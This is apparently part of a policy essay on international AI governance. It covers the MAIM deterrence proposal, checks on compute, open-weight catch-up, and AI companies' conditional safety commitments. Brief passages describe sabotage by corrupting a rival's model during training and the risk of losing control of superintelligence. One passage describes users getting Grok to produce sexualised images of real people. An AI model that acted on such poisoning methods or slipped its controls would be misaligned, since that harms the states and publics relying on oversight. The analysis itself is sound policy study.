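Ordinary retaliation is a poor way to deter a bid for superintelligence, because a country that won decisive power over its rivals would no longer need to fear them. Morrow found that agreements were hardest to sustain when one side was about to win a war, for the same reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, propose that rivals stop a country before it gains such power.

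Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A superpower that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of it, putting its rival's survival at risk, or keep control and become an opponent the rival cannot resist. Since the rival is in danger either way, they expect that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". Knowing this, each government should decide not to try.

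*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state could escalate attacks on a rival's AI development, beginning with cyberattacks, then corrupting the rival's model during training, and in the extreme case destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might make governments police their own companies.

Unlike the retaliation that protects prisoners, sabotage removes the gain from a violation, so it can work without a next round. But it has to be very likely to succeed. If a successful project would gain a country 10 points and a sabotaged one would lose it 2, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is at least 10/12, or 83%. If a successful project would gain it 100 points, the chance would have to be at least 98%.

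The historical cases are discouraging by that standard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear research and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The attack on Iran, carried out with Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. North Korea built its bombs anyway. In these cases the attackers were trying to disrupt a programme that their threats had failed to prevent. Only North Korea had nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the sabotage began, whereas the United States and China both have large arsenals.

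Critics of MAIM doubt that a state could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and a better training method leaves no visible trace. Defenders reply that these projects employ thousands of people, some of whom a foreign intelligence service can recruit or hack. That may be true today, but companies are tightening security to prevent theft, and the same measures would keep out spies whose reports might reassure a nervous rival.

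It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI capabilities grow by degrees, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A foreign official deciding whether to act on that announcement would have had to guess how close those models were. Defenders of MAIM answer that nuclear deterrence has also worked without precise limits, and that uncertainty may make governments stop well short of the danger. But it may equally lead them to think they can always go a little further.

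Escalation is the most serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits MAIM with one advantage over a race, that mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents physical attacks as a last resort and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this might also make an attack more tempting. Training runs also sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that mistook a failure for sabotage might retaliate.

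MAIM would be more credible as the penalty for breaking an agreement that set limits and provided for inspections. Without those, each side has to rely on espionage to infer both what the rule is and whether the other side has broken it.

### Checking computing power and training

Inspectors could most easily check the hardware. A common AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply, would occupy 100,000 of these chips for

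10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Analysts can find such a site from satellite pictures, building permits and power lines, and the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates based on such evidence. Chip sales records also help, and software can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to known servers.

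It is much harder to check what the chips are doing, because developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. The two kinds of work have also become more alike, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at practice tasks, uses most of its computing to generate answers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training to check the developer's account. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but no international agreement uses it.

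A fixed limit on computing would also weaken over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed eight times as many operations two years earlier. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and developers would resist each reduction.

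Some practices can only be checked from inside a company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down and to admit independent evaluators with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would admit them too. Such evaluators could examine training records and safety tests, which satellites can't observe, but only where a company or a government lets them in.

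How many parties an agreement needs depends on how quickly others catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If the leading American companies paused and Chinese developers kept their present pace, an open-weight model would match the American ones in about three months. Limiting its use would then require the cooperation of every government, company and group with enough chips to run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

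An agreement between the United States and China could still limit the largest new training runs, because most of the necessary computing power is in those two countries. A pause might also fail more slowly than the three-month figure suggests. Raschka compared public models, but the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Followers learn partly from the leaders' published work and from the answers the leaders' models give, so they might slow down if the leaders did.

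Amodei accepts a limit of this kind in his proposal. AsiaOne quotes him as writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If that lead is three months, the delay could be at most three months. He also wants tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models, which would lengthen the lead and leave more time for caution, though China would probably see them as an attempt to win.

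### Rules that do not depend on rivals

Governments and companies already ban using AI to make sexual images of children, and hardly anyone defends that ban by reciprocity. No government makes its ban conditional on other countries keeping theirs. British law has covered such computer-made images that look like photographs since 1994, and in 2025 the government announced that it would also ban AI tools designed to produce them.

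Something like a defection occurred around the start of 2026, when users got Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them apparently children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature. xAI's main competitors did not relax their own rules in response, though a company might do so if a rival released a better coding model with weaker safeguards.

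However, a large AI company has little reason to break the rule, since it would gain little revenue and could face prosecution. Not everyone accepts that a wholly artificial image is wrong in itself, either. The US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on such images in 2002, partly because making them involved no real child, and Congress replaced it with a narrower law. The norm has also restrained companies much better than anonymous users, many of whom break it with their own copies of a model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

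Some people oppose superintelligence on similar grounds, believing it is wrong to hand human decisions to machines even if the machines decide well. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can no longer understand them or take part in them. This objection would still apply to a system that was proven safe.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is closer to a conditional rule. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Evidence of safety could satisfy the first condition. The second concerns consent, and someone who thought developing superintelligence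 was wrong in itself would not accept that majority support could make it right. Neither condition mentions rivals, so the statement does not permit a country to proceed because another has. But most of the signatories were not building superintelligence, so they had nothing to give up.

In November 2026, people building advanced AI argued about the same principle. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Wang and Altman both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

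The three leaders therefore profess much the same norm, which forbids giving up authority to more powerful AI systems but not building them. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. The distinction is reasonable, but there are many steps between the two. A minister who approves every recommendation because the AI has always been right is still formally in charge. The norm could erode in this way without anyone openly rejecting it, much as officials could go on condemning torture while calling their own methods "enhanced interrogation". If letting AI decide allowed a government to act faster than its rivals, the rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

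### What the companies have promised

AI companies' written commitments show more clearly what each company expects of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

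Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible company pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Like the states that left the mine ban before Russia could attack them, Anthropic gave up an unconditional rule because it expected the rule to become too damaging to keep, not because a rival had defected.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it will do only in certain circumstances. Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models in either case. An appendix commits Anthropic to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence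 that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The word "every" makes the second commitment fragile, because one careless competitor close behind Anthropic is enough to release the company from both promises to delay. The policy ties "highly capable" to a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic said in November it had met, so these clauses may already matter. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

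A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework permits the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The third condition raises the same dispute as the extra half-point, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported that the company was rewriting it by August, so the clause may change.

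In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The main commitments of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence include no clause of this kind. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this.

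Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the text also gives a commercial reason, the trust of customers and the public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the government announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Accord also sets no limit on how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may build it.

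### If a rival openly defected

If a competitor close to the frontier announced that it was training a highly capable model without serious safeguards, the commitments, as worded, would have different implications.

| Commitment | What it depends on | Effect of the defection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Anthropic's own safeguards | None on its wording, but Anthropic has withdrawn it |
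| Anthropic's current promises to delay | A clear lead, or safe competitors | Neither promise applies |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Nothing a rival does | They continue |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | The rival's safeguards and four conditions | OpenAI may loosen its rules once the rival releases the model |
| Amodei's proposed slowdown | The American lead over China | It shortens or ends if the rival is Chinese |
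| White House Accord | Nothing a rival does | The controls and audits continue |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support | The call for a prohibition stands |

The Accord and the risk reports would probably survive, mainly because they are easy to comply with. A company can pay auditors and publish reports while training its next model as fast as before. With a long delay, it could lose customers, investors and its place at the frontier, and the companies have made their promises to delay conditional or withdrawn them. Similarly, states kept bans on bullets they could do without but abandoned limits on submarines.

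The conditional promises still have some value because a competitor can learn from them that its own caution will bring caution in return. Two developers in the payoff table need to know this before they both hold back. However, each company can rewrite its policy when it likes. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them amend it if they publish their reasons.

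The promises also require evidence that companies rarely have about one another. Anthropic must match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are safe, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards only after confirming that a rival lacks them. The auditors hired under the Accord could supply some of that evidence, but they report to the audited company's directors, so a competitor would learn what they found only if the company shared it.
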